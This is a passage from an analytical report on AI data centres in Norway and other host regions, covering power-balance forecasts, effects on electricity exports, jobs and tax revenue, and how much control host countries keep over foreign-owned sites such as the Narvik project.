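DNV's newest outlook goes further, forecasting that Norway's net exports of 23 TWh in 2025 will become net imports of about 1 TWh in 2032. A return to typical weather, rather than new demand, would account for a third of this fall, because Norway exported about 8 TWh more in 2025 than NVE's estimate of the surplus in such weather. DNV expects demand to grow by 28 TWh between 2025 and 2035 and generation by only 11 TWh. It expects data centres to use 13 TWh in 2035, even though it assumes that developers will complete just 12% of the proposed capacity within the next decade.

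More alarming figures assume that every data centre with reserved capacity gets built. Halvor Lie, who manages customer connections at Statnett, told an industry conference in September 2026 that these data centres would use 32 TWh a year if they ran at 90% of that capacity. On this basis, Håbrekke (2026), in *Datasentrene kan gi et stort strømunderskudd*, reports a possible national deficit of 30 TWh within four years. But 32 TWh of new demand would turn a surplus of 15 TWh into a deficit of only 17 TWh. To reach 30 TWh, other users would have to add some 13 TWh of demand, with no new generation. At the 70% that NVE considers realistic, the data centres would use about 26 TWh.

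Klassekampen's *Over halvparten av Norges kraftoverskudd kan gå til datasentre innen 2027* (2026) cites Statnett figures suggesting that new data centres could use 60% of Norway's power surplus by the end of 2027. That would be around 9 TWh, more than NVE expects all Norwegian data centres to use in 2030.

Norwegian forecasters have often overestimated demand. In 2021 Statnett expected consumption of 158 TWh in 2026, OE Digital reported, but NVE (2026) put consumption in 2025 at only 138 TWh. NVE's *Kortsiktig analyse utvikling av kraftbalansen til 2028* cut the previous year's estimate for 2028 by about 6 TWh because large projects were delayed. DNV's predicted deficit has also shrunk. Norsk Industri's *Energy Transition Norway 2024* (2024) predicted net imports of 10 TWh a year in the early 2030s, and the next edition predicted up to 5 TWh.

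Data centres could break this pattern. Ryssdal says nobody foresaw them, and in 2025 their consumption grew by 1 TWh, while new power plants added only about 0.6 TWh.

Norway's net exports nevertheless rose from almost 18 TWh in 2024, according to NVE (2025), to 23 TWh in 2025, by DNV's count. Mild weather had reduced the need for heating, which cancelled out the growth in other demand. The large fall in exports is therefore still a projection, although the extra consumption by data centres has been measured.

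### What the importing countries lose

Britain may lose the most. Volue, a power analytics firm, expects Norwegian exports to Britain to fall from 10 TWh in 2024 to 2 TWh in 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Norway’s Power Supply to Europe Threatened by Low Hydro Levels* (2025). To offset that 8 TWh annual loss, Britain would have to move abroad nine 100 MW data centres that run at full power all year.

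The whole 24 TWh fall in the Nordic surplus is less than 1% of Europe's electricity demand, so importers are more likely to pay higher prices and generate more of their own electricity than to have blackouts. Svenska kraftnät's study can't show the size of either effect, because its model assumes that electricity prices in Britain and on the Continent stay the same however much the Nordic countries export.

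Yearly totals also don't show the hours when imports are most useful, such as a calm evening in Germany or Britain. Volue expects the cables to stay in use, with more power flowing north to balance the power flowing south. A country could then import far less over the year and still get imports when it needs them most. That would be harder in a dry winter, when Norway needed to import for longer and its neighbours were also short of power.

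Restricting data centres in Norway would not necessarily preserve its electricity exports, because the Nordic countries trade in the same market. Companies are queuing for power across the region, and analysts quoted in *Varsler nordisk prishopp på strøm* (Vangsnes, 2026) warn that new sites in neighbouring countries could raise Norwegian prices even if Norway restricted its own. Electricity withheld from a data centre in Telemark might go to one in Sweden instead of to a British or German household.

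### Québec's exports in dry years

Québec's electricity exports have already fallen sharply, mainly because of a lack of water, and data centres contributed little to the drop. Hydro-Québec, the provincial government's power company, sells electricity to New England, New York and neighbouring Canadian provinces. Its reservoirs can hold roughly as much energy as the province uses in a year, so it can usually export through one dry year. But after low inflows in both 2023 and 2024, it held water back to let the reservoirs recover, and its exports in 2024 were less than half of those in 2022. In some hours, American power stations supplied Québec instead.

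New contracts will make the remaining exports less flexible. Hydro-Québec has agreed to supply Massachusetts with about 9.5 TWh a year for 20 years, over a 1,200 MW line through Maine, and New York City with about 10.4 TWh a year for 25 years, over a 1,250 MW line along the Hudson. These buyers have first claim on almost 20 TWh a year. In another dry spell, or if demand in Québec grows faster than supply, the company would first cut its day-to-day sales. Utilities that rely on those sales would have to buy elsewhere, mainly from gas plants.

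In 2022 Hydro-Québec expected electricity demand in the province to rise by about 25 TWh over ten years, as people bought electric cars and industry replaced fossil fuels. A gigawatt of data centres at full power would use 8.8 TWh a year, nearly as much as Massachusetts has contracted to buy. The company plans to add about 60 TWh of supply by 2035, which could serve both the data centres and the other growth in demand. Until that supply is available, a large new data centre would leave less electricity for export or for other customers in Québec.

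Winter is the most difficult season. Most homes in Québec have electric heating, so the province's demand peaks on the same cold mornings when New England is short of gas. A data centre that runs through those hours takes power when both places need it most. Qu and colleagues allocate more of the world's relocated computing to Canada than to anywhere else, so the effect on American customers for Canadian power could be large. But the effect of data centres on these exports is still inferred from planned demand, because the decline measured so far came from drought.

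### Turbines, transformers and chips

Data centres also compete with projects on other continents for equipment. In early 2025 the IEA found that buyers of large power transformers could wait up to four years and buyers of high-voltage cables two to three years, almost twice as long as in 2021. Companies that ordered large gas turbines that year often expected delivery around 2030. Chips have no comparable public waiting list, because the biggest customers reserve production in advance. New transmission lines take longer still, 8 to 15 years in Norway according to Ryssdal.

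A utility in a poorer country could plausibly wait longer or pay more for a transformer when a technology company can outbid it. Long waiting times alone do not prove this, because the same factories also supply wind farms, grid companies replacing old equipment, and countries building gas plants for homes and industry. To measure the effect of data centres, researchers would need to know who placed the orders and who lost a delivery slot as a result.

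Siting data centres by energy price could shorten the wait for gas turbines. A data centre in a congested hub may need its own gas plant, while one connected to a grid with spare hydropower doesn't. If a company would otherwise have ordered 150 MW of turbines, building in northern Norway instead leaves them for another buyer. This benefit disappears if Britain or Germany then orders a gas plant to replace the electricity it can no longer import. A data centre needs transformers and chips at either site, so the move does little to relieve those shortages.

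### Where the compute ends up

Few countries have much AI compute within their borders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which large providers rent out computing. Only 39 countries had any, and 30 had regions with graphics processors. China and the United States had 49 of the regions with graphics processors between them, and the other 28 countries shared 52. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference the "Compute South", and those with neither a "Compute Desert".

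Counting regions understates the gap because some regions are far larger than others. Epoch AI's 2025 data, also cited by Gomes, measure the performance of computing clusters instead. The United States had about three quarters of the world total, China about 15%, and all other countries combined roughly a tenth.

These figures measure concentration but do not show that cheap energy caused it. Most of this compute is in the United States, so a site in Norway or the Gulf spreads it over a few more countries. Chen and colleagues still expect fewer than ten American states and foreign countries to account for almost two thirds of the leading firms' electricity demand in 2030. Many of the new hosts are rich, and the sites' owners and main tenants are often the same American companies as before.

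A country without data centres can rent compute from abroad, and this has become much cheaper. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Gomes quotes. A clinic in Nairobi can use a model hosted in Narvik for very little money. Gomes objects that cheap access doesn't enable a country to train a model for its own languages and institutions, and that it leaves national data with foreign providers.

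It is harder to show that hosts such as Norway take investment away from poorer countries. A company that installs 100,000 scarce chips in Narvik can't install the same ones in Kenya, but it might never have chosen Kenya. Lokshin's results suggest that even if Norway accepted no more data centres, expensive credit and buyers' distrust would keep most export projects out of poorer countries, and the chips would probably go to Texas or Sweden instead.

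## What does the host region earn?

A large data centre spends money on wages, electricity, grid access and taxes in the host region, but most of its income goes to the owners and makers of the chips. Local workers and firms usually earn most during construction. Afterwards, the region's gain depends on a few permanent jobs, how much profit the owner reports to the local tax office, and what another buyer would have paid for the electricity.

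### Where one site's money goes

Suppose the 150 MW data centre from the earlier example stands in Norway, pays $30 per MWh for power and belongs to a foreign company. If its 100,000 chips are each rented out 70% of the time at $2.40 an hour, they bring in $1,472 million a year. The table leaves out interest and assumes 200 workers who cost $110,000 each, maintenance at 3% of the building's price, and grid fees of $5 per MWh.

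| Yearly payment | $ million | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 800 | Foreign manufacturers |
| Building and its equipment | 60 | Builders and equipment makers, some of them local |
| Electricity | 39 | Power company |
| Maintenance | 36 | Local firms and foreign suppliers |
| Wages and payroll taxes | 22 | Workers, state and municipality |
| Grid fees | 7 | Grid company |
| Property tax | 2 | Municipality |
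| Company tax | 3–111 | State |
| Profit after Norwegian tax | 395–503 | Foreign owner |

The range for company tax is wide because the tax depends on which subsidiary owns the chips and sells the compute. Norway taxes company profits at 22%. If the Norwegian subsidiary sells the compute, it reports a profit of $506 million and pays $111 million in tax. If instead a subsidiary in another country owns the chips and sells the compute, it pays the Norwegian company to run the building. If that payment covers the Norwegian company's costs of about $166 million plus a margin of 8%, the company reports a profit of $13 million and pays $3 million in tax. Tax rules require the subsidiaries to set a price that independent companies would accept, but a small margin is easy to defend for a company that takes little risk.

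Norwegian municipalities receive no direct share of company tax. They can charge up to 0.7% a year on the value of commercial property, but the law exempts production machinery. *Verdiskaping i norsk datasenterindustri* (Ingerød, Storo and Røtnes, 2024) cites American studies that attribute up to 80% of the investment in a data centre to technical equipment. If only the other 20% of a $1.2 billion data centre is taxable, the municipality can collect up to $1.7 million a year. It also receives part of the income tax paid by workers who live there.

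Land brings a single payment to whoever owned the site. Fafo, a Norwegian research foundation, describes a separate business in "powered land", zoned plots that already have access to electricity. A developer can therefore sell a grid connection at a profit before anyone builds a data centre, and the municipality that zoned the plot may get none of it.

Norway's data centres had a direct value added of 3.2 billion kroner in 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy Menon Economics for the government, reported in Digi.no's *Rapport* (2026). Value added is a company's sales minus what it pays others for goods and services, so it consists of wages and profit. The data centres used 3.2 TWh, which works out to one krone of value added per kilowatt-hour. Foreign owners accounted for 94% of the earnings.

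Between 20 and 40 øre of each krone stays in Norway, so less than 94% of the money leaves. The operators employed about 600 people. If each employee cost 1.1 million kroner, wages came to about 21 øre of every krone. Company tax could take at most 17 øre of the remaining 79, and takes less once companies deduct interest and the write-off of equipment. Norwegian owners would keep about another 4 øre. The rest goes to foreign owners and lenders or pays for equipment.

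The 3.2 billion kroner figure is uncertain. Ingerød and colleagues at the consultancy Samfunnsøkonomisk Analyse estimate the operators' own value added at 562 million kroner for 2024. The industry grew quickly between those years, but not enough to explain a nearly sixfold difference. The 2024 estimate excludes cryptocurrency miners, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

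Much of the work created by the data centre that Green Mountain is building for TikTok near Hamar, in south-eastern Norway, will end when construction does. Before construction began, Menon forecast an investment of 29 billion kroner, 8,300 person-years of construction work and about 300 permanent full-time jobs at a capacity of up to 150 MW, according to Datacenter Forum. The permanent workforce would need almost 28 years to do as much work as the builders and their suppliers. Green Mountain later reported that the first three buildings had supported 4,700 full-time equivalents and added 6.1 billion kroner of value, in line with the forecast.

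Bulk, a majority Norwegian-owned company, has spent about 5 billion kroner since 2014 on a campus in Vennesla, in the far south. It has more than 50 permanent employees there, according to the Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to value creation and jobs*. At the busiest time in 2024, 550 people worked on the site. Project work that year took 370,000 hours, equal to around 210 full-time jobs at 1,750 hours each. Construction has come in stages over a decade, which gives local firms more time to train people and win contracts than a single two-year project would.

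Most permanent jobs at data centres involve keeping the power, cooling and security systems running. Teknologirådet, the technology advisory body, sees little sign that the centres will bring many jobs in programming or AI (Resvoll, 2026). According to Fafo, the cloud services and language models that run there often come from global technology companies. These companies' programmers can work anywhere.

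Even so, 50 steady jobs can matter a lot in a small municipality that has lost a factory. Ingerød and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2023, data-centre operators created about 1.5 million kroner of value per full-time worker, compared with 1.3 million for Norwegian business as a whole, and paid above-average wages. Data centres also don't need a harbour, so they can bring jobs to inland places that export industries avoid.

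### Jobs per megawatt

*Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that Norwegian data centres directly employed 677 people in 2024. The figure comes from Statistics Norway, and Teknologirådet's expert group also uses it. Members of the industry's trade association had 508 MW of installed data centre capacity that year. Dividing the 677 jobs by that capacity gives 1.3 jobs per MW. The association itself counted 403 employees and 327 contractors based at the sites, or 1.4 per MW.

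Alcoa's aluminium smelter in eastern Iceland directly employs about 500 people and makes about 350,000 tonnes of metal a year. At 14 MWh a tonne, it draws an average of 560 MW, so it has 0.9 direct jobs per MW. Including the several hundred contractors who also work there brings the figure close to the data centres' 1.4 jobs per MW.

The data centres look better still if jobs are compared with the electricity they actually used. They ran at only about half their installed capacity in 2024, which gives about 2.7 direct jobs per MW in use. But a half-empty building needs almost as many guards and technicians as a full one, so the ratio falls as customers install more servers. In 2025 the roughly 600 operator staff in Menon's analysis ran sites that drew 365 MW on average, or 1.6 jobs per MW. Including cryptocurrency miners would also lower the 2024 figure, to 1.0 job per installed MW if the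 miners had 150 MW and the 677 workers already included their staff.

Most Norwegian data centres in 2024 rented space to many customers, which takes more staff per MW than running a very large site for one user. The new sites are mostly very large ones with one user. Comparing data centres with aluminium smelters also favours the data centres, because aluminium needs more electricity per worker than most other industrial products. Menon finds that data centres have as many jobs per MW as power-intensive industry in general, or fewer.

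Whether data centres create more value than traditional industry is more disputed. Norwegian Data Center Industry cites an earlier Menon estimate that they create twice as much value per unit of energy as traditional power-intensive industry. Bredin and Løndal (2026), in *Ny rapport*, write that Teknologirådet finds they create considerably less value than traditional industry. Resvoll (2026), in *Rapport*, writes that a report from the research institute SINTEF and the university NTNU also finds less local value creation. Both sides could be right, because total value added includes profits that go abroad, while local value creation leaves most of them out. But foreign companies also own some of Norway's smelters, including Alcoa's at Mosjøen, so a fair comparison has to subtract the profits they send abroad as well.

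Øystein Eriksen Søreide, who heads the technology employers' association Abelia, thinks Teknologirådet's report shows huge potential for new Norwegian business but plays down the benefits. Teknologirådet's director, Tore Tennøe, replies that the organisation does not oppose data centres and wants a debate about which ones should come first (Wilhelmsen and Andreassen, 2026, *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet*).

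### How consultants count indirect jobs

Industry and government estimates are much higher than 677 because they include people who don't work at a data centre. Indirect jobs are at the data centre's suppliers and their own suppliers. Induced jobs come from the spending of all these workers, for example in shops and restaurants. In Denmark, Microsoft (2026) estimates that each operating job at its data centres supports 4.6 extra jobs in local companies up to 2028.

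Such estimates generally start with a table of what each industry buys from the others. If **d** is what the data centre spends in each industry, and the matrix **A** holds the purchases that each industry makes per krone of output, the total output **x** needed to serve the data centre is

**x** = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹**d**

where **I** is the identity matrix. With a single industry, this becomes 1 ÷ (1 − a). If suppliers spend 30% of every krone on other domestic suppliers, one krone from the data centre leads to 1.43 kroner of output. The consultant then divides output by the average output per worker to get jobs.

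The result is very sensitive to imports. If the suppliers mostly resell foreign cooling machines and transformers, they may spend only 15% at home, which lowers the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.18. A table based on the average construction firm may not reflect this. The output-per-worker step has a similar weakness, because an importer can have large sales and few staff.

A high multiplier can also mean that the data centre employs few people. By Microsoft's ratio, 50 operating jobs would support 230 others. If the owner automated ten of the 50 jobs and kept buying the same services, the ratio would rise from 4.6 to 5.75, even though the region would have lost ten jobs.

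The usual calculation also assumes that the workers would otherwise be unemployed. Norway expects labour shortages, so an electrician hired for a data centre will often come from another project. If 80% of the 280 workers in this example would have found other jobs, the data centre adds only 56 jobs. For the other 224 workers, any benefit is the rise in their wages.

Ingerød and colleagues, consultants commissioned by the trade association, made the most influential Norwegian forecast. The association's members reported about 4,400 full-time equivalents in 2024, of which 3,686 were at suppliers working on their projects. Drawing on earlier impact studies, the consultants used an average of 35 person-years to establish each MW, within a range of 20 to about 60, and 2.5 to 5 direct and indirect jobs per MW in operation. They assumed that companies would build all 2,200 MW then reserved on the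 grid. Their forecast peaks at 25,000 full-time equivalents in 2031, a figure the Norwegian Government quotes in its strategy.

The same forecast has about 10,000 jobs in operation and 2,900 in maintenance after the building work ends. The number of jobs per gigawatt-hour falls from 2.2 in 2024 to 0.8 from 2034. The 0.8 figure depends on the borrowed ratios, and the consultants give a range of 0.5 to 1.1. Menon's 2026 scenarios are lower, at 4,000 to 9,300 full-time equivalents in 2035 if data centres use 17 to 37 TWh. That is about 0.25 per gigawatt-hour, less than a third of the earlier forecast's 0.8, though the two may count different groups of workers.

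Some job estimates add up many years of work and are easy to misread. Green Mountain's *Economic Impact Report* credits a 16.5 MW site at Rennesøy, near Stavanger, with 1,600 full-time equivalents. The total appears to cover everything since construction began in 2011, so it represents about 120 jobs in an average year. The underlying study by Aslesen, Gierløff and colleagues (2024), *Ringvirkninger av Green Mountain sitt datasenter på Rennesøy*, uses the company's actual spending, so it is more reliable than a forecast, but it does not show what the workers would have done otherwise.

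Some real benefits are hard to include in any model. The IT company Evidi is opening an office near Skien partly because Google is building a data centre there, and Norwegian suppliers could learn to design cooling systems and sell them abroad. The trade association hopes for a supplier industry like the one that grew up around North Sea oil. But as Ingerød and colleagues acknowledge, the benefit to companies that use cloud services depends little on where the servers are. Norway would therefore get most of that benefit without hosting them.

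### What the power would have earned anyway

Old hydropower dams are very profitable because their electricity sells for much more than it costs to produce. Economists call this extra profit resource rent, the income above a normal return that an owner earns from a scarce natural resource. In Norway the public gets most of it, because the state, counties and municipalities own about nine tenths of the hydropower capacity and the state levies a special tax on the rent.

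The gain from selling power to a data centre is the difference between what it pays and what the dam's owner could have earned from the best alternative, such as exporting the electricity or selling it to a factory. Suppose a public power company sells the illustrative site 1,314,000 MWh a year at $30 per MWh, for $39.4 million. The table shows the company's gain under four alternatives, after any charges for using export cables.

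| Best alternative for the power company | Income from the alternative, $ million | Gain from the data centre, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Export all of it at $27 per MWh | 35.5 | +3.9 |
| Sell all of it to a factory at $30 | 39.4 | 0 |
| Export half at $27 and spill the rest of the water | 17.7 | +21.7 |
| Export all of it at $50 | 65.7 | −26.3 |

The third case is trapped power, where the region has the best reason to welcome a data centre. In the last case, the power company signed a long contract at a fixed $30 and export prices then rose. The contract would have paid off if prices had fallen instead, so it was partly a bet on future prices.

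The Norwegian Government argues that using power in data centres at home, "rather than selling it abroad", lays the foundation for Norwegian value creation and a global supplier industry. The argument is reasonable if the data centre brings taxes, wages and skills that exports would not. These benefits add to the difference in power income and have to be counted in the same way. Suppose Norway would otherwise export the power at $27, and the site's workers would otherwise have earned 80% as much. Norway then gains $13 million a year, made up of $3.9 million on power, $4.4 million in wages, $1.7 million in property tax and $3 million in company tax. The site spends about $90 million a year in the country, assuming that half its maintenance spending goes to Norwegian firms.

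If the owner reported all its profit in Norway, the country would gain about $121 million. Which subsidiary sells the compute can therefore matter more to Norway than all the wages and the price of the power combined.

If a factory would otherwise have used the power, the region gives up the wages and taxes the factory would have paid. If the factory would have paid as much for power and employed as many people, the region gains only any extra tax the data centre pays. A power company looking at its own accounts has no reason to notice this, because the lost wages and taxes don't appear there.

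Ingerød and colleagues point out that demand from data centres raises the value of the electricity Norway produces. But in the domestic market, other customers, including households, pay most of that increase, so the country as a whole gains only on what it exports.

Municipalities with dams gain little when data centres move to the region. The main taxes and fees that power plants pay them depend on how much the plants generate or could generate, so a mountain municipality receives the same amount whether the electricity goes to a data centre next door or a factory in Hamburg.

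### Tax discounts that came and went

Norway and Sweden both offered data centres a lower electricity tax until they abolished their schemes in 2023. Norway introduced its discount in 2016, when countries were competing for the largest American sites, and gave data centres the same reduced rate as some other power-intensive businesses.

Electricity tax discounts could cost the state a lot per job. In 2022 Norway's ordinary electricity tax reached about 15 øre per kilowatt-hour, while the reduced rate was about half an øre. For a site that uses 1.314 TWh a year, a discount of 14.5 øre per kilowatt-hour is worth 190 million kroner a year. If the site employed 200 people, the state would give up nearly a million kroner a year for each job, almost as much as the worker's wages and payroll taxes.

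A discount like this pays for itself only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere and brings in more than the discount costs. If two countries offer the same discount to the same company, neither becomes more attractive than the other, and the one it chooses collects less tax. Several data centres opened quickly in Norway while the discount applied, but companies kept coming after it ended, with reserved grid capacity rising from about 2,200 MW in November 2024 to 4,220 MW in 2026. The AI boom would have increased demand with or without the discount, so this comparison can't show how many sites the discount attracted, but it does show that Norway no longer needed to offer it.

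Norwegian Data Center Industry argues that data centres now receive none of the subsidies that traditional industry gets. Smelters pay no electricity tax on the power used to make metal, which is nearly all the power they use, and the state compensates them for the carbon costs included in power prices. The usual justification is that a smelter sells metal at a world price and might otherwise move to a country with coal power. A data centre can move too, but a discount on grid fees or electricity tax makes little difference to its owner. At the illustrative site, the 190 million kroner (about $19 million) equals 1.3% of yearly revenue.

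### Empty buildings in Guizhou

A region that prepares for data centres can also lose money if customers don't come. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in south-western China, began trying to attract data centres around 2014 with cheap electricity, a cool climate and strong official support. Apple stores Chinese customers' iCloud data there, and Huawei and Tencent have built large sites. In 2022 the central government made Guizhou one of eight hubs in its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which sends computing work from the crowded coast to inland provinces.

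These companies gave Guizhou an industry it was unlikely to attract otherwise. But much of the work that moves inland is storage and backup, which needs few people and pays less than computing for customers on the coast. Guizhou also competes with other inland hubs that offer cheap land and power.

The AI boom made overbuilding a national problem. Chinese news outlets reported in 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. Local governments had encouraged construction, and many investors had little experience running data centres. Some had built for training models just as more customers wanted inference close to their users. The 80% figure covers all of China, so Guizhou's idle share could be much lower or higher.

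If a region borrows $60 million at 5% over 20 years for roads, water pipes and a substation, it has to repay $4.8 million a year. The investment looks safe if a full data centre would bring in $8 million a year in fees and taxes. But if the site runs at 20% of capacity and payments fall in proportion, the region receives $1.6 million and has to cover the other $3.2 million from its own budget. A building can also become outdated while it stands empty, because AI servers now need liquid cooling and much more power per rack than older halls were built to supply.

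### Iceland's move from cryptocurrency to AI

Iceland shows how a host region can replace unreliable customers without building more power plants. Many of its data centres relied on cryptocurrency miners, who run computers around the clock to win new units of currency. Miners need little besides cheap power, and they can leave quickly when cryptocurrency prices fall. Landsvirkjun, the national power company, stopped accepting new mining customers in December 2021. In April 2024 the reward for mining a block of Bitcoin halved, as its rules require about every four years. When Icelandic power companies let mining contracts lapse that year, they could offer the electricity to AI companies.

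AI customers can afford to pay far more for power than miners can. If a miner earns $120 from each MWh, a $100 rise in the power price leaves it almost nothing for machines and staff. The chips at the illustrative site earn up to $1,600 per MWh. Iceland gains from this difference only if its power companies raise their prices. An extra $10 per MWh on a 100 MW contract would bring in $8.8 million a year, most of it for the state if Landsvirkjun is the seller. If the price stayed the same, the AI company and the building's owner would keep the benefit, apart from any extra jobs and taxes.

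The same change has begun in Norway. According to Fafo's list of the largest sites, the AI company Nscale has taken over a 30 MW cryptocurrency mining site in Glomfjord, in the north. Mining uses a third of the electricity at a site in Tydal, in central Norway, which has a 180 MW connection. The Norwegian Government says several municipalities were disappointed by how little data centres brought them, especially where the sites turned out to mine cryptocurrency. A new tenant can reuse the grid connection and perhaps the building, but the local council gains little unless the tenant hires more people or pays more tax.

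## What can a host country control when foreign companies own the data centres?

A host government can stop a data centre by refusing a permit or cutting the power. Using one is far harder, because whoever holds the administrator accounts decides what the chips calculate and for whom. Autonomy here means the host country's ability to decide who uses its electricity and compute, and to keep essential services running even if a foreign company or government objects. It depends on several layers of control, which different companies often hold.

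### Control by layer

| Layer | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can redirect it to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Municipality or state, if the owner breaks the conditions | Planning, safety and environmental authorities | Owner, by selling the site |
| Grid connection and power contract | Grid company in an emergency; state through rationing | Grid company and energy regulator | Power company, when the contract ends |
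| Building and cooling | Owner or operator | Owner, operator and safety authorities | Owner, when the lease ends |
| Chips | Owner or operator | Owner, and the tenant for chips it rents | Owner, when the rental contract ends |
| Operating software | Administrators; the maker, if the software needs a valid licence | Administrators and, in part, the maker | Administrators |
| Tenant's data and models | Tenant | Tenant, and courts with power over it | Tenant |

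The host has the most control in the top two rows of the table. But cutting off a site's electricity stops every customer at once. If a site runs a foreign chatbot and stores a Norwegian hospital's records, the grid company can't disconnect only the chatbot.

Norway requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to register, according to the Norwegian Government's *The data centre industry*. The register records who operates a site and how large it is, and an inspector can check the locks, backup generators and electricity meter. Neither shows what a tenant is computing, and often the building's owner doesn't know, because tenants encrypt their data.

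Redirecting compute to its own uses is the hardest form of control for a host country to exercise. Suppose Norway wanted 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at the 150 MW site described earlier for its hospitals during a crisis. Emergency laws let many governments requisition property in wartime, so the state could probably take the machines. Its engineers would then have to erase them, install new software and find models to run, because they could not use the previous tenant's encrypted models. The chips should work for a while without their maker's help, but they would get no security updates or spare parts. A contract signed in advance would give the hospitals the same number of chips within hours.

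TikTok, whose original parent company is Chinese, rents its site near Hamar from Green Mountain, which the Israeli property group Azrieli bought in 2021. The municipality zoned land for the building, but TikTok decides what runs inside it.

### What happened in Narvik

In July 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* presented the Narvik site as the company's first AI data centre project in Europe. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips, would design and build it. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker each expected to own half of it. The plan was for 230 MW, with a possible 290 MW more, and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

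The announcement linked the project to Norway's "sovereign AI goals" and to sovereign compute in Europe, but it committed OpenAI to very little. OpenAI welcomed the chance to be "an initial offtaker", meaning an early customer. The two owners, rather than OpenAI, promised to "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. The announcement gave no number of chips, price or date for this access.

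Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI never signed a contract with Nscale for the site. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI told ITPro that it was going ahead in Norway and would get its compute there through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). This may be why *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in September.

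The ownership also changed. In March 2026 Aker and Nscale announced that their joint venture would become part of Nscale, which therefore owns the site. Aker exchanged its half share in one Norwegian site for a smaller share of a company that also builds in Texas and Britain. It became Nscale's largest shareholder, but the largest shareholder can hold well under half of a company. Fenstad calls Nscale Aker-owned, and *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) describes it as dominated by Kjell Inge Røkke, the Norwegian investor who controls Aker.

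Microsoft's contracts may leave few chips for anyone else. If the $6.2 billion covers five years at $2.40 per chip-hour, it pays for about 59,000 chips. The 30,000 new ones would bring Microsoft's total to about 89,000, compared with 100,000 chips in the original plan. The estimate is rough because the newest chips rent for more and use more power. ITPro's account of the deal mentions no chips reserved for Norwegians. The promise of priority access seems to have lapsed, or to depend on what Nscale has left over.

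Norwegian authorities had a say in where and how Nscale builds. Statnett granted the grid capacity under rules that applied regardless of who would use the chips. Local politicians agreed to a study of seawater cooling for Nscale's data centre at Bjerkvik, in Narvik municipality, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. They required the company to document how warmer water would affect marine life and, if construction damages a forest where people play and walk, to replace it.

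The regional energy group Nordkraft also helps run the site, through a joint venture with Nscale to manage the Narvik facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. The venture brings local staff and knowledge of the building and its power supply, but it doesn't give Nordkraft a say in what Microsoft computes.

The change of customer was a private matter between companies. Norway's Security Act lets the government stop activity that threatens national security, and in 2021 the government blocked the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled company. Stopping a contract with an American company already used throughout the Norwegian public sector would be much harder to justify. The delay was also outside the state's control. The building contractor Hent now has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish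 them in 2027.

### What the 90% figure counts

Foreign companies own 90.6% of Norway's data centre capacity, measured in megawatts, according to the Teknologirådet report of October 2026. The headline claim that nine in ten data centres have foreign owners misstates this figure, which measures capacity, not the number of data centres.

Counting companies gives a very different result, with more Norwegian-owned operators than foreign-owned ones. In August 2026 Norway had 115 registered data centres, including those that firms run for themselves, and 61 commercial operators, according to Fafo's *Datasenternæringen i Norge* (2026). Tveitdal (2026), in *De største datasentrene i Norge eies fra skatteparadiser*, traced the owners of 60 operators and found that 31 were Norwegian-owned and 24 foreign-owned. But 24 of the 31 Norwegian-owned operators had less than 1 MW of capacity each, while nine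 of the 11 operators with at least 20 MW had foreign owners.

The foreign-owned share in megawatts depends heavily on how one classifies a few large companies. Teknologirådet puts connected capacity at 964 MW, above Statnett's 800 MW. If the 90.6% foreign share applies to that total, Norwegian owners have only about 91 MW. Tveitdal counts Bulk's data centre company, which has over 100 MW, as foreign-owned. Teknologirådet presumably did the same, since Bulk's capacity alone exceeds 91 MW. Other accounts describe Bulk as majority Norwegian-owned. Both descriptions can be right if the data centre company has different shareholders from its parent. Reclassifying 100 MW as Norwegian-owned would lower the foreign share to about 80%.

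Narvik will have a bigger effect on the foreign share, raising it to 92% if its 230 MW is counted as foreign capacity. If Aker's role meant it was counted as Norwegian, the share would fall to 73%, although Microsoft would still rent most of the chips. NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, reports the finding without explaining how Teknologirådet classified companies with owners in several countries.

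*Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Reynir Jóhannesson of the data-centre trade association called Teknologirådet's figures outdated and objected that nobody outside had seen the calculations. At the time, Teknologirådet had released only a summary. It published the full report the next week and told Wilhelmsen and Andreassen that the report discloses all its sources and calculations. Tveitdal separately counted nine of the 11 largest operators as foreign-owned, so the general finding looks sound even if the exact figure is doubtful.

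Sverre Gotaas, who chairs Teknologirådet, thinks this level of foreign ownership challenges national security and the economy, according to Digi.no's *Nesten alle datasentre eies av utlendinger* (2026). He complains that Google, TikTok and a data centre essential for health records have the same standing in the grid queue. Gotaas also runs the Herøya industrial park, whose companies compete with data centres for power, so he has an interest in the outcome.

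The ownership share is a better guide to where profits go than to who controls important services. A Norwegian-owned building full of Microsoft's servers counts as Norwegian capacity, while a foreign-owned building that houses the tax authority's own machines counts as foreign, even though the tax authority controls access to them.

In Britain, too, a small number of global companies own or control almost all of the data centres, according to *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), a study by CITP, a British trade-policy research centre. By the study's count, Britain had 348 data centres and 117 operators at the end of 2025, but the ten largest groups had about three fifths of the capacity.

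### How far the CLOUD Act reaches

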